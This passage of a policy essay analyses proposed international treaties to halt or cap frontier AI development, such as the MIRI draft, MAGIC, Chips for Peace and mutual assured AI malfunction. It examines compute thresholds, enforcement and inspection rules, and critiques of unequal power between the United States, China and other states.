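Hendrycks and colleagues describe a form of deterrence that does not depend on a treaty. They argue that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence, since the rival would either dominate the others or lose control of the system. A threatened power could corrupt the rival's training data, hack its cooling equipment or, at the extreme, bomb its data centers. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes, which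 could escalate to nuclear war. Countries with no say in the standoff would also face that risk.

Between 50 and 100 models had already passed the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 operations by mid-2025. Developers would need approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Members would have 120 days to put any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, under monitoring at a declared site. The draft also bans research that would make general AI more capable, with exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars. It draws on the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention, as *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had done two years earlier.

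In Plan A, a later proposal from the AI Futures Project, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines the plan and finds that such a pause weakens with time, because computing power keeps growing and a country that cheats can reach the frozen frontier sooner. Under its assumptions, an agreement could leave both powers better off while preserving their shares of strategic control, but countries with no share would still have none.

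### Where the nuclear comparison fails

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, that digital technology is hard to detect, that private companies do much of the research, and that experts disagree about the danger. Hatz thinks the comparison is still useful, partly because it shows which nuclear policies would not work for AI.

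O'Keefe admits that AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, a difference that matters most to poorer countries. A country can run its hospitals and banks without enriched uranium, so losing access to it does limited damage. The MIRI draft would deny AI chips to states outside the treaty and require permission to sell them any chip made with 28-nanometer or finer technology. That includes the processors in ordinary phones and laptops, so staying out would harm a state much more than staying out of the NPT harmed India.

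How far the TWAIL critique applies to these treaties also depends on whether developers can control a superintelligence. A government can usually control a nuclear weapon, which makes the right to own one valuable. If Scher and colleagues are correct that nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence, the right to build one is worth nothing, and a ban takes no useful privilege from anyone. A monopoly such as MAGIC's would be an enormous privilege if developers could control what they built. Critics and defenders of the treaties therefore need to settle this technical question before they can agree on what privileges the rules would distribute.

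In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control all dangerous nuclear activities. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz discusses, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They think the NPT became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. If the United States founded MAGIC while ahead in AI, China could suspect that MAGIC was also meant to preserve American dominance. But the NPT's history shows that two rivals may agree once they fear each other, and then write the rules for other countries.

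### A compute line has to move

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, if a model takes 10^26 operations to train now, an equally capable one would take about a sixth as many a year later.

| Years from now | Operations needed for an equally capable model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
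| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

A treaty with a fixed limit of 10^25 operations would therefore forbid this model after one year but allow it after two. Even the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 would allow the model after about two years and seven months. After five years, the model would need about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, which 16 H100 chips could perform in little more than a week. The draft does not require monitoring of a cluster that small.

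Scher and colleagues used an older estimate of threefold progress a year, at which their limit would last a little over four years. They recognized this problem and concluded that a treaty must stop research on better algorithms as well as large training runs. If the research ban worked, the compute limit could stay unchanged for longer. But someone would have to decide which research to ban, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) does not settle that question.

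If research continued, the limits would have to fall by a factor of six each year to keep the same capability out of reach. In two years, the MIRI draft's threshold for needing approval would drop from 10^22 operations to about 2.8 × 10^20, which a cluster of 16 H100s can perform in about five hours. A university that could run a week-long project without permission in the first year might need American and Chinese approval for an afternoon's experiment by the third. The rule would apply equally to every university, but those in countries without their own inspectors would depend most on other governments.

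The NPT's 1967 cutoff never needed adjusting, because better technology cannot change whether a country had exploded a device by then. An AI treaty, by contrast, gives considerable power to whoever can change its limits. Hausenloy and colleagues would have MAGIC lower the limit over time but do not say who within MAGIC would decide. Under the MIRI draft, the head of a technical body can change a limit at once for security reasons, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both approve it. Either country can therefore block a lasting reduction. Together they can raise the limit for every member, and no other member has a vote.

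Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest regular reviews by an expert panel, which could lower the limit whenever a new model matched earlier performance with less compute. This would make the decision less political, although governments would still have to choose the experts and the tests. They also point to the European Union, where the Commission can update a compute threshold without new legislation. The European Parliament and the member governments can each block such a change, but most countries would have no such power under the MIRI draft.

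### The five questions applied

TWAIL writing on AI has not assessed these four designs, and Simpson's book is much older than all of them. Applying the five questions to them therefore extends the existing critique.

The criterion for ranking states is most troubling in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks and colleagues define rogue actors as terrorist groups and "small pariah states". They want to restrict destabilizing AI to "rational actors" and keep decisions with "more responsible states". They mention North Korea's conduct, in the form of cyber thefts, but don't say what a state would have to do to stop being a pariah. Their pariah state closely matches Simpson's outlaw state. American officials also called India "responsible" when they wanted to exempt it from the nuclear trade rules.

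O'Keefe's proposal gives weaker states the best chance to take part, because recipients of benefits would help shape the whole agreement from the start. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to agree first and then attract other states, using economic sanctions where other incentives fail. A signature given under threat of sanctions would be poor evidence of consent. Chesterman's *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) cites a 2024 United Nations estimate that seven rich countries belonged to all seven of the leading AI governance initiatives, while a hundred countries belonged to none. Asking those hundred to sign a finished treaty would again exclude them from shaping the rules.

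A member of Chips for Peace could, in theory, join the upper rank by regulating its own frontier developers well, but no state could do so under MAGIC because the laboratory would have no equal. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would be the first members of the Executive Council and could admit others by consensus. Its drafters expect to add states with significant power or leverage over AI development. This criterion favors the Netherlands, home to the only company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, over Nigeria.

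The MIRI draft improves on the NPT by distributing duties more equally. The United States and China would have the same 120 days as everyone else to declare their computing clusters, whereas the NPT set deadlines only for non-nuclear-weapon states. Members of the Executive Council would also pay for the treaty's regular budget.

The same draft mostly judges actions rather than governments. But it presumes that any unauthorized AI development beyond its limits is aimed at superintelligence, so it would treat a careless developer the same as a reckless one. It also penalizes withdrawal by requiring a departing state to give up or disable its large AI clusters and chipmaking equipment, even if that state had broken no rule.

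### Equal limits, unequal enforcement

A universal ceiling avoids the most obvious objection to the NPT, because the same limit applies to every country. American and Chinese companies would also give up the most, since they are the closest to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would lose its technological lead.

The ceiling would still include something like a cutoff date. Owners could keep running models trained before the agreement, however large, and could modify them with up to 10^23 operations, but nobody could train a new model to rival them. The drafters explain that people have already downloaded many older models, which nobody can recall, but this reason does not apply to models that companies keep on their own servers. A Brazilian developer that wanted to train a model of the same size from scratch on Brazilian material could not do so unless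 the technical body made an exception.

If the developer settled for a smaller model that needed 5 × 10^23 operations, it would have to open its code and data to the technical body's staff, use only approved techniques and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. A company in California would face the same procedure, but Brazil, unlike the United States, would have no inspector at either site. Brazil could dispute a refusal only before the Executive Council, where the United States and China would decide.

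Scher and colleagues model their surprise inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but change the voting rule. Under the Convention, any member can demand an inspection of another, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council vote to stop it. In their MIRI draft, an inspection needs consensus on the Executive Council, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own territory. Each would still watch the other through its intelligence agencies and monitoring at declared sites. Indonesia would be much less able to find out whether either was cheating. The Convention's rule has mattered less in practice than it might suggest, though, since no state used it in the treaty's first 25 years.

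Amendments raise a similar problem. Under the MIRI draft, they take effect once the members of the Executive Council agree, and other states may only make recommendations. NPT amendments bind only the states that ratify them, so on this point the MIRI draft protects ordinary members less than a treaty that critics already consider unequal.

The most serious objection is that the draft lets any member hack, seize or bomb facilities in any country, including non-members, on credible evidence of work aimed at superintelligence. Other members promise not to retaliate. In practice, only a few states could carry out such attacks. The Executive Council would review them afterward, but the United States or China could apparently prevent a finding against itself by withholding consensus.

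Scher and colleagues propose safeguards that would have been useful before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An attack must be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker must publish its reasons and may not seek regime change or territory. But their precedents include the bombing of Iraq in 1998, the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025. They cite the precedents to show that their measures are feasible, but none shows that anyone could use such measures against a great power.

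The legal basis for using force against states that never join is also doubtful. A treaty cannot cancel their protection under the UN Charter, which forbids force except in self-defense or with the Security Council's authorization. The draft invokes self-defense, but it requires only that dangerous AI work be imminent, not that an attack be imminent. Simpson has suggested that preventive self-defense might be seen as an attempt to extend legalized hegemony, and this treaty's members would formally accept it.

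The MIRI draft fits Simpson's definition of legalized hegemony more closely than the American chip controls do. Two powers would treat each other as equals and hold special rights, with some duties in return, under a treaty that other states had signed. The draft would fit the definition even though its ceiling applies equally to everyone, because the two governments would control how the ceiling is interpreted, revised and enforced.

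### The case for confinement

Defenders can reply that a catastrophe would also strike countries that don't build frontier AI. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 percent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. A country with no frontier developer gives up little today by accepting a ceiling and could gain a great deal from other countries' restraint. This is a stronger form of Nye's defense of the NPT, because every country would face the danger. Abungu and colleagues' argument about injustice supports the same conclusion.

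Wider access could also increase the risk. If any developer that succeeds in building frontier AI might lose control of it, each additional developer adds to the chance of disaster. More chips in more places would also make monitoring harder. These are strong arguments against correcting the inequality by giving every country the means to build frontier AI, but they don't address critics who want the same restraint for all and object only to who enforces it.

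*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) finds a gap in the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book that the MIRI draft starts from. Even if superintelligence would be fatal, it does not follow that a treaty is the best way to prevent it or that governments need one now, and the book argues much less fully for those claims. Scher and colleagues respond to part of this objection by arguing that nobody can predict when AI will become dangerous and that a later treaty would have to control more hardware and possibly the everyday use of models.

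Gomes (2026) challenges the assumption that restriction makes people safer in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative push users toward smuggled chips, foreign providers and tools that nobody monitors. Gomes's evidence includes an American case over at least $160 million worth of smuggled Nvidia chips. Gomes also notes that only 39 countries host public cloud computing regions, so models with published weights are one of the few ways other countries can build some capacity of their own.

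This objection is strongest against *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, which would restrict both chips and the weights of models that terrorists could use. It is weaker against the MIRI draft, which leaves existing published models in circulation and lets members buy chips for supervised use. Gomes does not want unrestricted access either, and proposes safeguards built into chips and an international body with some of the IAEA's functions. The disagreement is partly about whether countries should get a governed alternative before the restrictions begin.

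Some defenders also point out that the incumbents in frontier AI are companies rather than states. Chesterman observes that a small number of private companies decide what to build, how quickly and with what safeguards, although states still have great power over them. This complicates the comparison with the NPT, whose nuclear powers owned the weapons they agreed to regulate. If the American government signed a halt, it would be restraining some of its own richest companies.

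Those companies could still benefit from a halt that let them sell their existing models but barred new competitors. Their governments might share the advantage through taxes and military contracts, and O'Keefe warns that states may treat national champions leniently. A treaty with only states as parties therefore needs to specify what their companies must do.

### Terms that would answer the critics

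Binding duties on incumbents would have to be definite enough for a court to apply. A judge could easily decide, for example, whether a government had missed a deadline or turned away an inspector. The MIRI draft already has some definite duties, such as the 120-day deadline, and it could add a duty to either license large existing models to other members on published terms or retire them. The Marshall Islands cases suggest that members should also accept a court's jurisdiction in the treaty itself, without a reservation that lets powerful states opt out.

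An expiry date is harder to design. Plan A has a restart date, whereas the MIRI draft has unlimited duration and does not specify the conditions for lifting its restrictions. If a halt ended automatically while superintelligence was still uncontrollable, everyone would have a reason to prepare to race. The treaty could instead keep the ceiling in force and let the special powers of the United States and China lapse after, say, ten years unless a majority of the other members renewed them. Weaker states would then keep the leverage that non-nuclear states lost when they extended the NPT indefinitely in 1995, without putting the ceiling at risk.

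The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a precedent for sharing votes over a limit that changes over time. If consensus fails, members can tighten the protocol's controls by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries, and the result binds every member. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the protocol as a model of cooperation but do not use its voting rule. Ozone-damaging chemicals had much less military value than frontier AI, so the United States and China would probably not accept the same rule for every decision, but they might accept it for raising the ceiling. Other countries would then have a say before the two powers agreed to resume work that could endanger everyone.

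A technical body could still lower the limit quickly in an emergency. Scher and colleagues defend a small Executive Council because it can act fast, but speed does not justify leaving amendments to two governments or letting each block inspections of its own sites. Members could elect some of the council by region and send inspectors from countries with no frontier developers. The treaty could also require the Security Council's approval for any use of force outside immediate self-defense. China, Russia and the Western permanent members could each veto that approval, so the rule would protect states friendly to them better than others. It would also make a decisive response to a real threat less likely, which is a serious drawback if Scher and colleagues are right about the danger.

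Benefits need funding that donors cannot easily withdraw. O'Keefe notes that some people in the Global South think the IAEA's assistance programs have fallen short, and warns that a recipient might take shared chips or model weights and then leave the agreement. Providing cash, training and remote access to models instead would reduce that risk. The treaty could require incumbents to pay into a fund before the restrictions began and suspend their council votes if they fell behind. A United Nations member already loses its General Assembly vote once it owes two years' dues. The Montreal Protocol's fund, which developing and developed countries govern in equal numbers, would be a good model for deciding how to spend the money.

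The United States and China might accept some of these terms because they would need more help from other countries to halt AI development than to race. A company can train a model without Malaysia's permission, but enforcing a treaty against secret training would require Malaysia to find and monitor chips on its territory. Southern governments could offer that cooperation in return for votes and benefits, which answers the question Abungu and colleagues left open of what a coalition could withhold. *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (2026) suggests that these governments should not wait, because advanced AI may reduce the global economy's need for the South's labor, markets or political cooperation. They would have the most bargaining power before the treaty took effect, while the incumbents still needed their signatures.
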